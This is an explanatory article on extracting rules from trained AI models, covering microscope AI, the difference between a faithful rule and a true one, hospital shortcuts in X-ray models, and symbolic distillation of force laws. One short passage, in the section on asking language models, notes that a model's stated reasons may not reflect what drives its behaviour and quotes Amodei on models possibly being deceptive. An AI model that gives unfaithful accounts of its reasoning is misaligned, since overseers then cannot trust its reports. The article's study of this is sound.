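# Extracting new knowledge from trained AI models, and whether it helps people check what the models say

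## What it means to extract knowledge from a trained model

Extracting knowledge from a trained AI model means deriving a rule, concept or hypothesis that people can use, either from the numbers inside the model or from a systematic study of its behaviour. One reason to do this is that some models are better than any person at tasks such as playing chess or predicting a protein's shape from its sequence, and part of what makes them good may be something nobody has yet discovered. Another is that people who must accept or reject a model's answer, but could not have produced it themselves, have little to judge it by. A rule taken from the model might help them.

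Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) make the usual scientific argument for extracting knowledge from models in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network computes its output from its input. They argue that if an AI system outperforms the tools people have designed in some field, it probably represents something about the world that people don't know, and that people could learn it by studying those representations. How far to trust that inference depends on what a network contains and how training put it there.

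### Weights, activations and the missing rule

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. The input, say a chess position or a stretch of DNA, enters as a list of numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, its weights, adds up the results, and passes the sums through a fixed function, often one that turns every negative number into zero. If z is the list that enters a layer, the list that leaves it is

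f(Wz + b)

where W stands for the layer's weights, b for a few added constants and f for the fixed function. The last layer's list is the output: a probability for each legal move, perhaps.

At the start, the weights are random and the output is useless. Training then repeats one operation, often millions of times. The computer runs an example through the network and calculates a single number, called the loss, that measures how far the output is from the desired one. It then calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Nobody writes rules into the network. Sharkey and colleagues observe that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the resulting mechanisms. Amodei (2025), in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, compares the process to growing a plant,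 where the grower chooses the water, light and trellis but does not control the plant's exact shape.

Once training ends, the weights usually stay fixed, but the activations, which are the numbers that pass between the layers, change with every input. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* describes them as the combination of neurons that fire in response to a particular input, where a neuron is one position in a layer's list of numbers. In AlphaZero, the program that Google DeepMind trained to play chess by having it play against itself, one late layer produces 16,384 activations for a single board position.

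Researchers can inspect all of this exactly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, contrasts networks with brains on this point, since researchers can read a network's internal states and change them at will. But these states can still be hard to understand, because training lowers the loss without making the arithmetic easy to follow. Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things because, Amodei explains, a network can express more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. A network may also learn a method that no person would think of. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, by using Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, and researchers understood its method only afterwards.

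*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compared six vision models and found no correlation between a model's scores on standard tasks and how well people could make sense of its features. Models with broad, general-purpose pretraining were harder to interpret than conventionally trained models of the same size. Six models is a small sample for testing a correlation, and one of them, DINOv3, was among both the most capable and the most readable of the general-purpose models. Still, the result doesn't support the hope that a readable rule will appear once a model performs well enough. Amodei notes the same gap between performance and understanding in biology, where models have become better at predicting DNA and protein sequences, but the patterns they predict often give biologists no insight.

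### Knowledge as something that transfers

Most of this work can define knowledge by its use, without settling whether a network can "know" anything. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) defines a concept as a unit of knowledge. Knowledge is information that helps to solve a task, and a unit is minimal, with nothing irrelevant in it. Researchers can test whether something meets this definition by passing it to another agent, human or machine, and checking whether that agent then does better at the task. In the paper's everyday example, a person who has grasped the concept of a beak can use it to identify beaks in birds.

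Under this definition, one agent can pass a concept to another through well-chosen examples instead of words, as when a chess coach sets a pupil puzzles on one theme. This helps when the concept has no name yet. The definition also doesn't specify why the information helps. Data often contain shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the answer without being its cause, such as a mark left by one hospital's scanner. A shortcut would pass the transfer test as long as the second agent's data came from the same source.

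Superhuman performance need not involve knowledge of this kind. Schut and colleagues name three possible sources: computing power, new ways of reasoning over what people already know, and knowledge that people lack. If a program wins only because it examines far more continuations than a person can, people can learn little from it except to look further ahead. The other two sources are worth studying, and Schut and colleagues group them together as superhuman knowledge. The two are hard to tell apart in practice, since a new combination of familiar ideas can be as surprising as a new idea.

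Schut and colleagues draw human knowledge (H) and machine knowledge (M) as two overlapping circles. The overlap can be large even when a model hasn't learned from human examples. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts could be read accurately from the network's activations, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. The part of M outside H is machine-only knowledge, which is information that a model uses to do a task well and that no person yet has. Schut and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, a strong move that surprised both Lee and the commentators.

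The picture also leaves out a lot, as Move 37 shows. Everyone could see the move, but seeing it did not reveal why it was good. People have long studied the games of strong programs and distilled patterns from them by hand, which is extraction from behaviour. Schut and colleagues object that a person who does this interprets M in terms of H and is likely to find concepts she already has words for. They start from the model's activations instead. Chess was a good place to try this first because centuries of recorded games give a fair estimate of what H contains, and Elo ratings measure how well anyone plays. In medicine or biology, the limits of human knowledge are much harder to determine, so it is harder to support a claim that a concept lies beyond them.

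### Microscope AI

The idea of studying a network's internals to learn about its subject matter, with little interest in its outputs, goes back at least to January 2015, when the interpretability researcher Chris Olah published *Visualizing Representations*. He compared pictures of a network's internals to the view through a telescope. We learn something about the telescope, he wrote, but the remarkable part is what we learn about the stars. He also held that understanding a model *has* to imply understanding the data it works on.

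The full proposal, under the name "microscope AI", appeared in November 2019, when the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger wrote up his conversations with Olah as *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. Researchers train a model to predict some body of data, then use interpretability tools to find out what it has learned. People or some automated procedure act on those findings, but the model itself never does. Hubinger illustrates the difference with Google Translate, which is normally valuable for the translations it produces. A microscope version would be an interface to all the linguistic knowledge implicit in the system, which a linguist could use without asking for any translations. In the comments, Olah confirmed that the account was accurate, credited the term to his colleague Nick Cammarata, and traced much of the idea to Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen.

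The microscope was primarily a safety proposal. Hubinger and Olah worried about agents, systems that take actions in the world in pursuit of a goal, and saw the microscope as a way to benefit from a capable model without building an agent. People must then take the actions themselves, and must first understand the knowledge they are acting on. Olah thought microscopes were unlikely to compete with agents, and he had more hope for other uses of interpretability, chiefly auditing models for faults.

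Daniel Filan, reviewing the post later, proposed Go as a test. Players had had strong open-source programs for a couple of years and had changed their openings after watching them play, but to his knowledge nobody had learned anything new about the game from the programs' internals. He could not tell whether this was because nobody had tried. Schut and colleagues have since had more success with chess, taking concepts from AlphaZero's activations and teaching them to four grandmasters.

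Olah also conjectured that very simple models would be easy to read, while somewhat larger ones would be muddled because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need. Stronger models would become clearer again up to about human level, after which their concepts would stay crisp but grow alien. The findings of *Capability ≠ Interpretability* are in some tension with the middle of this progression. The last stage matters more here because machine-only knowledge, by definition, lies beyond human level. Olah expected the abstractions at that stage to be extremely useful to anyone who can absorb them, but to take more and more effort to understand.

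By 2025 the proposal had become more modest and practical. Sharkey and colleagues describe microscope AI as training a network to model a data set, then using interpretability techniques to understand the predictors it has found, some of which may be new. They present it as an alternative to conventional statistics, which they say relies on human assumptions, typically looks for linear relationships and cannot handle very large data sets of mixed kinds. The chess work is one of their examples. In another, researchers trained a network on defendants' mugshots and judges' decisions to find out how facial features affect judgments. In a third, researchers analysed an image network and discovered features of cell shape that predict which proteins an immune cell expresses. This definition no longer includes the 2019 idea that the microscope should replace a deployed agent. A laboratory can both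 study a model in this way and deploy it, and it then matters whether the findings help anyone check the model's outputs.

### Faithful, true, usable

People who say they have found out what a model has learned may mean different things. They may mean that the rule they extracted is faithful, which means it describes what the model computes. They can test this by intervening, which means changing an input or an activation to see whether the output changes as the rule predicts. They may also mean that the rule is true of the world, which they have to test in the domain itself, without the model. Someone who wants to rely on the model's answers will also ask whether a person can use the rule for verification, which means establishing that an output is correct rather than just feeling surer about it.

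The most common mistake is to assume that an explanation faithful to the model is also true of the world, and the inference that opens Sharkey and colleagues' review can lead to it. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) describes a case in which that inference fails. Researchers trained models on planetary orbits and examined the activations with probes, simple models trained to read a chosen property from them. The models predicted the planets' paths accurately but consistently failed to internalise Newtonian mechanics, so even a perfect account of such a model would describe something other than the law of gravity. The paper concludes that interpretability interprets the model and not the world. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) likewise holds that only evidence from outside interpretability can establish what a model's mechanisms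 reveal about the world. Good performance suggests that a model holds some useful information, but it does not show that the information is the law a scientist is looking for.

*Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) makes a finer distinction among fidelity to the model, recovery of the true generating mechanism, and validity under intervention. The last two both concern the world, but they differ because a rule that holds under undisturbed conditions can fail when someone changes them.

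A rule extracted from a model can describe the model accurately without being true of the world. In an invented example, a seed bank trains a network to predict from a photograph whether a seed will germinate, and the network does better than the botanists. Analysts find that it predicts failure whenever the photograph has a bluish tint. When they add the tint to other photographs, the predicted chance of germination drops. The rule is faithful to the network but false of seeds, because the tint came from a blue lamp in the room where the oldest stock happened to be kept. The rule still helps botanists check the network, because they now know to ignore its prediction when a photograph is bluish.

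Meanwhile, one of the botanists notices a fine ridge on many of the seeds in the photographs that the network scored highest. She sows a thousand seeds, and the ridged ones sprout more often. But when the analysts paint the ridge out of the photographs, the network's predictions don't change. Her rule is true of the seeds but unfaithful to the network, and she can use it to check predictions by looking at the seed. Finally, the analysts produce a formula in forty measurements of surface texture that matches the network almost exactly and also holds up in the sowing trials. It is faithful and true, but nobody at the bench can apply it by eye or explain why it should hold. If she runs it on a computer, she gets the network's answer again, with no new grounds for believing it.

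Which of these failings matters depends on what the rule is for. *Explainable AI* (2026) identifies discovery, optimization and certification as the main uses of explanation, and associates them with science, engineering and auditing respectively. A scientist seeking a discovery can accept the ridge, because a hypothesis can be true even if it came from misreading the network. An auditor certifying the network would most want to know about the tint.

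### Extracting and asking

With a language model, an obvious alternative to all this work is to ask the model. Stated reasoning is what a language model writes when it works through a problem or when someone asks why it gave an answer. It takes almost no effort to get, and it is in words that people already understand.

AlphaZero's network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who is winning, and a model of protein structure outputs positions in space. Neither can give reasons for its output, so extraction is the only way to learn the reasons from these and other models without language. A language model could comment on AlphaZero's games, but its commentary would be a hypothesis about another network's computation and would need the same tests as a hypothesis from a chess coach.

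Researchers can question a language model as well as extract knowledge from it, but the ease of questioning does not make the answers reliable. A model's stated reasons may not reflect what drives its behaviour, so *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* does not count them as faithful extraction. Amodei similarly says that asking a model whether it is deceptive is a little like asking a man whether he is a terrorist. One may learn something from how he answers but can hardly rely on it. Extraction is also limited, especially for models that cannot answer questions. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* reports finding no general method that extracts rules, equations or graphs from pretrained models of tables and time series and then validates them.

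## Checking whether the model holds anything to extract

Researchers can get an explanation out of almost any network, including one that has learned nothing worth knowing. For example, symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits the inputs and outputs, and it returns a formula whether or not a simple one exists. So it makes sense to check first whether the model does better than experts, and whether it still does on data without the shortcuts in its training set. In game-playing systems, part of the advantage may come from a search program that runs on top of the network. Even a network with a real advantage of its own may have learned many local rules that each cover a few cases, rather than a general one.

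### Fresh data and the hospital shortcut

Developers usually hold back part of their data for testing. The model hasn't seen these cases, but they come from the same hospitals or instruments as the training data and share their quirks. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) showed how much this matters in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*. They trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. They scored it by the chance that it ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The network scored 0.931 on held-back X-rays from the same two institutions, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University.

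About a third of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, against about one in a hundred at the NIH, so a network could do well at predicting pneumonia by recognising the hospital. Networks trained to identify the hospital were right more than 99.9% of the time. Sorting the X-rays by hospital alone would have scored 0.861.

Zech and colleagues then removed the shortcut by choosing training X-rays so that pneumonia was equally common at both institutions. The network did about as well on X-rays from Indiana as on those from the two training institutions. When they made pneumonia ten times as common at one institution as at the other, the network's score rose on X-rays from those institutions but not on those from Indiana. A rule extracted from this unbalanced network might have described the network faithfully, but it would have been partly about which hospital an X-ray came from.

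### Race in medical images

Zech and colleagues could remove their shortcut because they knew what it was. Gichoya and colleagues reported a harder case in *Reading Race* (2021), the preprint of their 2022 paper. Their networks predicted a patient's recorded race from X-rays, CT scans and mammograms, which doctors cannot do from these images. On the measure Zech and colleagues used, the networks scored 0.96 on whole chest CT scans and 0.84 on mammograms.

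Gichoya and colleagues found that the networks still worked on images from other hospitals. They also checked whether body build or the distribution of diseases could explain the result, but body-mass index alone scored 0.55 and disease labels 0.61, far too little to account for it. The networks even worked on X-rays so heavily filtered that people could hardly tell what they showed.

*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Lotter, 2024) traced part of the networks' advantage to the way staff take and process the images. Changes in these technical settings shifted the networks' predictions of race, and the settings differed between racial groups in the original hospital data. Lotter expects that many other factors contribute, so the cause is only partly known. The advantage looks like machine-only knowledge because the networks use information that no expert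 has and the advantage holds up elsewhere. A researcher could easily have attributed it to some unknown feature of anatomy and published a finding that was really about radiography. Networks that predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina raise the same question.

Testing at another hospital is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because it exposes shortcuts specific to one hospital but misses those that many hospitals share.

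### Strength that comes from search

Schut and colleagues listed computing power as a possible source of superhuman play. In a program such as AlphaZero, which combines a network with a search through possible continuations, researchers can measure how much computing power contributes by switching the search off. Silver and colleagues (2017) did this in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* with AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself. The program had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when the network alone played whichever move it rated highest. The earlier version that beat Lee Sedol was rated 3,739, so the network alone was weaker than a program that people had at least a slim chance of beating.

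Even so, such a network may be worth studying. During training it learns to imitate the moves its search preferred, so some of what the search discovers ends up in the weights. The network could contain more knowledge about some kinds of position than any person has and still lose games through simple miscalculation. The comparison is mainly a reason not to credit the network with everything the whole program can do. This problem doesn't arise for an X-ray classifier, which computes its answer in a single pass with no separate search.

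### The inductive bias probe

None of these checks can establish whether a network has learned one rule or many. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for this, called an inductive bias probe. A foundation model is one that developers train on a large body of data and then adapt to new tasks. Inductive bias is the kind of function a learner tends to settle on when it extrapolates from little data. A physicist who sees a few of the forces on a planet will use Newton's law to fill in the rest, and a model that has learned the law should do something similar. Although it is called a probe, the test examines only the model's behaviour, not its activations.

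The researcher first proposes a world model, which assigns a state to every input. In the board game Othello, the input x is a list of moves and the state φ(x) is the resulting board. The researcher then makes up a small dataset in which the output depends only on the state, for instance by labelling each board 0 or 1 with a coin toss. The researcher fine-tunes a copy of the trained model, which means training it a little more on these examples, and records what it predicts for new inputs. The researcher then repeats the process with a fresh copy and a new dataset. Vafa and colleagues used 100 datasets of 100 examples each.

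There are no right answers for boards outside the dataset, because their labels would be coin tosses too. The test therefore measures whether the model treats inputs alike when, and only when, they share a state. If m_D(x) is the prediction for x after fine-tuning on dataset D, the score for respecting states is

R-IB = P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given that φ(x) = φ(x′) )

and the score for distinguishing states is

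D-IB = 1 − P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

where P is the probability over datasets and pairs of inputs. Both are necessary. A model that answers 0 to everything respects states perfectly but distinguishes none of them. The published scores are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

Exact agreement is too strict a test when outputs are continuous, so Vafa and colleagues measure how closely the predictions for two inputs track each other across all the fine-tuned copies. They compare this with the result for an oracle, a simple learner that receives the true state and fits the same small datasets. If the model extrapolates from the same state as the oracle, the two will treat the same pairs of inputs alike.

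### Five laws of gravity

Vafa and colleagues applied the test to planets. They simulated 10 million solar systems with Newton's laws, wrote each one as a sequence of positions, and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position. The transformer had 109 million parameters (weights and added constants). Its R², the share of variation that the model accounts for, was above 0.9999. A hundred steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the squared error from assuming that the planet doesn't move.

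The model did badly on the inductive bias probe. The state here consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and the small datasets contained simple functions of it. After fine-tuning on these datasets, the model often made different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state and similar predictions for orbits in very different states.

A second experiment tested for the law of gravity directly. Newton's law makes the force F between a planet and its star proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model to predict the size of this force, took its predictions on five samples of solar systems, and used symbolic regression to find a formula for each sample. They got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was

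F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

which doesn't contain the distance at all, and neither do two of the others. An oracle that made its predictions from the true states yielded Newton's law on all five samples, so the procedure can find the law when the predictions obey it.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The evidence that it lacks a single law is stronger than the evidence that it has five. All the predictions came from one fine-tuned network, and when predictions are poor, symbolic regression is likely to fit the errors, which vary from sample to sample. Whether the model has five laws or none, an analyst with only one sample would have had a formula and no warning that the next sample would give a different one.

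They also ran a small test of three 2025 language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the remaining forces. The models weren't told that these numbers were forces. Most of their answers were poor, although such models are trained on plenty of physics. The test used only five solar systems and no fine-tuning, so it provides little evidence of what the models could do if told what the numbers were.

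### Walkers and Othello boards

The same pattern of good predictions and weak inductive bias appeared in two simpler settings. In the lattice task, a walker moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of up to five positions, and the state is its position. In Othello, the models learned from 20 million games. Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of sequence model, and in both settings every model's top prediction was a legal move more than 99% of the time. The table gives their scores, with the scores of untrained models of the same kind in brackets.

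| Model | Lattice: respects states | Lattice: distinguishes states | Othello: respects states | Othello: distinguishes states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 (0.35) | 0.80 (0.75) | 0.63 (0.23) | 0.80 (0.99) |
| LSTM | 0.78 (0.46) | 0.92 (0.72) | 0.56 (0.44) | 0.61 (0.68) |
| Transformer | 0.48 (0.27) | 0.68 (0.74) | 0.70 (0.71) | 0.62 (0.84) |
| Mamba | 0.57 (0.26) | 0.87 (0.77) | 0.68 (0.30) | 0.73 (0.93) |
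| Mamba-2 | 0.62 (0.24) | 0.86 (0.79) | 0.65 (0.47) | 0.69 (0.90) |

On the lattice, training mostly helped, though scores fell as the line grew longer. In Othello, training made every model worse at telling boards apart. Vafa and colleagues found that this likely happens because two different boards can allow the same next moves, and a model that only has to predict moves can treat them as one without predicting any worse. The transformer's score for distinguishing boards was 0.46 when they allowed the same moves and 0.63 when they did not, and the other four models also scored lower when the moves were the same. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the right one.

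A model with a low score may still have learned something about the board from training. After fine-tuning, the trained transformer correctly said which colour had more pieces 96% of the time and the untrained one 75%, although the two had almost the same score for respecting states. Models with better scores did tend to do better on such new tasks, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97.

Other researchers have also found that Othello models represent the board internally. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), linear probes read the contents of each square from a transformer's activations with 99.4% accuracy. When the researchers deleted the directions the probes relied on and trained new probes, accuracy fell to 33%, which is chance for a square that can be empty, black or white. This suggests the model stores the board in one place, in a form that is easy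 to read.

But a model can contain readable information without using it in the way a reader would expect. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) trained the same transformer on Othello and on three simplified versions of the game. Probes could read the board well in all four. The researchers then edited the activations to flip the colour of one piece and checked whether the predicted moves changed to suit the new board. Each simplification of the rules made these edits less effective, even in a version where the legal moves still depended on the whole board. However, a failed edit does not prove that the model doesn't use the information. In a world of moving discs, edits along the probes' directions failed, but the researchers could still set the model's state with a separate map from the discs' positions to activations.

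### Does fine-tuning hide what the model knows?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) object in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that fine-tuning damages the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. They repeated the planetary experiment without changing the trained transformer's weights, using a linear probe to predict the force from its activations. On 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. A linear probe on the raw inputs reached only 0.45, so much of the accuracy came from the transformer's processing of those inputs. After full fine-tuning, the model's own force predictions had a correlation of 0.05.

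The fine-tuning data may explain this. Every star in them had the same mass, whereas the original training data covered a wide range of masses. Internò and colleagues argue that training on such narrow data rewards a model for discarding information the task no longer requires. After fine-tuning, the activations tracked the planet's speed and distance less well than before, but tracked its mass just as well.

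Fine-tuning can also mislead in the other direction. The networks had never learned to predict a simulated supernova properly, and linear probes found almost nothing in them. Yet a fully fine-tuned network reached a correlation of 0.71, evidently because it had learned the task during the test.

This result is a serious objection to treating a low score as proof that a model lacks the knowledge, but it doesn't show that the transformer holds Newton's law. The formula that Internò and colleagues derived from their probe contains the term 1/r², but also a leftover term in the distance and one of the masses. More importantly, they trained the probe on true forces, so it shows that someone who already has the concept of force can find it in the activations. The inductive bias probe tests whether the model uses that concept when it learns something new. Both results can be true of the same network.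 Only the force probe would have helped an astronomer before Newton, and she would have had to know already what to look for.

### Training choices that favour Newton or Kepler

In another reply, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) accept the negative result but attribute it to the way Vafa and colleagues trained their model. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word, so the model started with no information about which bins were close together. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues examined the published model and found that it had only partly learned which bins lie next to each other. Without accurate positions, it could hardly compute distances, let alone forces.

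Liu and colleagues gave their own transformers continuous coordinates, and added noise to the past positions during training so that small errors would not build up. The models now predicted orbits well, but what they learned depended on how many past positions they were given. With a hundred, linear probes could read the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, the probes could read the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well. What the first model learned resembles Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses, while what the second learned resembles Newton's explanation of orbits in terms of force.

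A line of arithmetic shows why two positions have this effect. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where a is the planet's acceleration. The two known positions supply everything except a, so a model that sees nothing else must work out the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. The researchers had in effect made the force the only thing left to learn. Their task was also easier than the original, with one planet, one time step and a star whose mass never changed, so the models did not have to learn how force depends on mass.

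The "Keplerian" models also predicted better over long stretches. This is a problem for microscope AI, because someone who picks the most accurate model to study would pick the one that fits ellipses. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) argue more generally, in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, that training a transformer to predict the next item in a sequence does not particularly push it to compress the past into a compact state. They propose also training it to predict its own next internal state.

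Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the binned coordinates and a transformer of about the original size, but trained it on only 100,000 orbits. They fine-tuned it on 25 known forces per orbit and scored how closely the directions of its predicted forces matched the correct ones, where 1 is perfect agreement. The plain model scored 0.337. A model that predicted the planet's movement relative to its star, with an extra training objective about change over time, scored 0.544 and beat the plain model on 13 of 16 test orbits. That result is still far from Newton's law, and it comes from a single training run.

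All of these tests require someone to name the right state or quantity in advance, which nobody can do for an unknown law. Vafa and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both acknowledge this limit. Comparing formulas across samples is the part of the planetary experiment that carries over most easily to a new field, because researchers can see that five formulas disagree without knowing which is true. They still have to guess which variables to include. Liu and colleagues suggest that symbolic regression might search a network's activations for simple relationships without anyone having to say beforehand what the law is about.

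## Turning a network into a formula or an algorithm

In the 1990s, researchers who wanted to know what a neural network had learned often tried to rewrite it as a set of rules. Robert Andrews, Joachim Diederich and Alan Tickle surveyed their methods in 1995. Some methods looked for a rule behind each unit in the network, while others ignored its internal workings and looked for rules that gave the same answers.

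Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik's 1996 program Trepan builds a decision tree, a branching series of questions about the input that leads to an answer, without looking inside the network. It fits the tree to the network's answers instead of the correct ones, and when it runs short of real cases, it makes up more and runs them through the network. Craven and Shavlik measured the tree's fidelity by how often it agreed with the network on new cases. A deeper tree can usually agree more often, but it soon becomes unreadable, since a tree ten questions deep can have 1,024 endings. Because this kind of fidelity measures only whether the answers agree, a tree could match a network on every case and still reach its answers by a different route.

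Later researchers have tried to describe what a network computes both briefly and faithfully. In physics and astronomy, they design the network so that short formulas can replace its parts. For small networks trained on arithmetic, they work out the algorithm from the weights.

### Symbolic distillation

Most programs for symbolic regression imitate evolution. They assemble formulas at random from a list of operations, keep short ones that fit the data well, and vary those to make the next generation. The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the search soon becomes impractical. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) ran one such program, Eureqa, directly on simulated data about six bodies attracting one another. It returned a meaningless formula that fitted the data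 badly.

Their own method, symbolic distillation, uses a network to break the problem into smaller ones. The first step is to choose a network whose structure suits the subject. For particles that push and pull on one another, they used a graph network, which computes the acceleration of particle i as

aᵢ = g( vᵢ, Σⱼ f(vᵢ, vⱼ) )

where vᵢ lists the particle's properties, such as its position and mass. The function f takes a pair of particles and produces a list of numbers, called a message. The network adds up all the messages that reach particle i, and the function g turns the total into an acceleration. Both functions are small neural networks, and the researchers train them together on known accelerations. Newton's mechanics has the same form, since the forces on a body add up and the total, divided by the body's mass, gives its acceleration. But the training data don't include forces,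 and nothing requires the messages to resemble them.

The second step is to keep the messages short. A network with a hundred numbers in each message can spread the information about a force across all of them. Cranmer and colleagues prevented this either by allowing only two or three numbers, to match the dimensions of the space, or by adding a penalty for large messages to the loss. The penalty pushes a number towards zero unless it helps the prediction. They also argued mathematically that each message must be a linear transformation of the true force if it has as many numbers as the force has components and the network predicts perfectly for any number of bodies. The message may be a rotated or stretched version of the force, but it contains the same information.

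The researchers then record the inputs and outputs of f and g, and run symbolic regression on each function separately. If each search has to cover a billion formulas, the two together cover two billion, whereas a search for both at once would have to cover a billion times a billion combinations. The program returns the best formula it found at each length, and the researchers choose the one where the added length brings the largest proportional drop in error. Finally, they replace the two small networks with the formulas to get a single equation, and refit its constants to the original data. Refitting corrects errors that have built up along the way, but it also means that only the equation's form comes from the network, because its constants now come from the data.

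### Force laws that were already known

Cranmer and colleagues first tried the method on simulated particles whose force laws they had chosen. The table covers four laws (electric charges, springs, and attraction that weakens with distance or with the square of the distance), each in two and three dimensions. The middle column gives R², which measures how well the true forces account for the messages.

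| Limit on the messages | Match with the true forces | Laws recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None (100 numbers) | 0.000 to 0.036 | 0 of 8 |
| Two or three numbers only | 0.947 to 1.000 | 8 of 8 |
| 100 numbers, penalty on their size | 0.002 to 0.004 for charges, 0.977 to 1.000 for the rest | 6 of 8 |
| 100 numbers, penalty on their information content | 0.185 to 0.883 | 4 of 8 |

The network with no limit on its messages often predicted accelerations about as well as the others, but symbolic regression recovered none of the correct laws from it. The search still returned formulas. For one of the attraction laws, the formula switched between two constants depending on whether one particle was above the other. Someone who didn't know the true law would have had only the poor fit and the odd form as warnings.

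These were all rediscoveries, and the most successful version required the researchers to know how many components the force had. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) removed this requirement in *SymTorch* by gradually pruning the messages during training, and they recovered the laws in all four systems they tried.

### A new formula for dark matter

Cranmer and colleagues then turned to a problem with no known answer. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and cosmologists want to predict a halo's properties from its surroundings. The researchers used a simulation of the universe with 215,854 halos and tried to predict the overdensity at each one, which is the fraction by which the density of matter there exceeds the average.

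After training, only one of the hundred numbers in each message still varied noticeably. Symbolic regression on the two parts gave

δᵢ = C₁ + eᵢ / (C₂ + C₃Mᵢ), with eᵢ = Σⱼ (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆rᵢⱼ)^C₇)

where δᵢ is the overdensity, M is a halo's mass, rᵢⱼ is the distance between two halos, and the Cs are fitted constants. The average error was 0.088. A formula that the researchers designed by hand, using the total mass of the neighbours within a fixed radius, had an error of 0.121. They also extracted a formula that used speeds instead of masses, because astronomers can observe speeds more directly. Its error was 0.120, about the same as that of the hand-designed formula, which needs the masses.

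Cranmer and colleagues describe both formulas as new to cosmology, but the first has familiar elements. The fitted value of C₇ is about 20, so a neighbour's contribution drops almost to nothing beyond a certain distance, and the sum behaves much like the hand-designed sum within a fixed radius. The dependence on the halo's own mass reflects a relationship between mass and environment that cosmologists already knew. The exact combination was new, and the researchers left most of its physical interpretation for later work.

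They also tested whether the formula held outside the range of the training data. They removed the fifth of the halos whose overdensity was above 1, trained a new network on the rest, and got a formula of the same form. The errors were:

| | Halos used in training | Denser halos, left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Extracted formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The formula did worse than the network on the training halos, so it must have left out something that the network used. On the denser halos, the network's error more than doubled, while the formula's rose by only 10%. Whatever the formula left out evidently did not carry over to denser regions, so a formula that matched the network more closely would have made less accurate predictions there.

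This is the best evidence in physics so far that distillation can give people a relationship they did not have. But the relationship is within one simulation, which programmers built from known laws of gravity. In their 2025 review, *Introduction to the Special Issue on Symbolic Regression in the Physical Sciences*, Bartlett, Desmond and colleagues expect most discoveries to be of this kind. They doubt that symbolic regression will find fundamental laws to rival general relativity, and see more promise in using it to find large-scale patterns that are too hard to derive from the laws that govern their small parts.

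### Gravity from thirty years of orbits

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues applied the method to the solar system. They used the positions and velocities of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) at half-hour intervals from 1980 to 2013. They trained a graph network on the first thirty years and kept the last three for testing.

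The researchers built a good deal of physics into the network. It computed one force for each pair of bodies and applied it to both in opposite directions, following Newton's third law. It then added up the forces on each body and divided by a trainable number representing the body's mass, following his second law. It received only the relative positions of the bodies, so its output could not depend on where they were in space. The researchers also rotated the data at random during training so that the network would not favour any direction, and expressed distances and forces on logarithmic scales. The network still had to learn the masses and how the force depends on mass and distance.

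From more than a hundred million candidate formulas, symbolic regression chose

**F** = −G M₁M₂ **r** / r³

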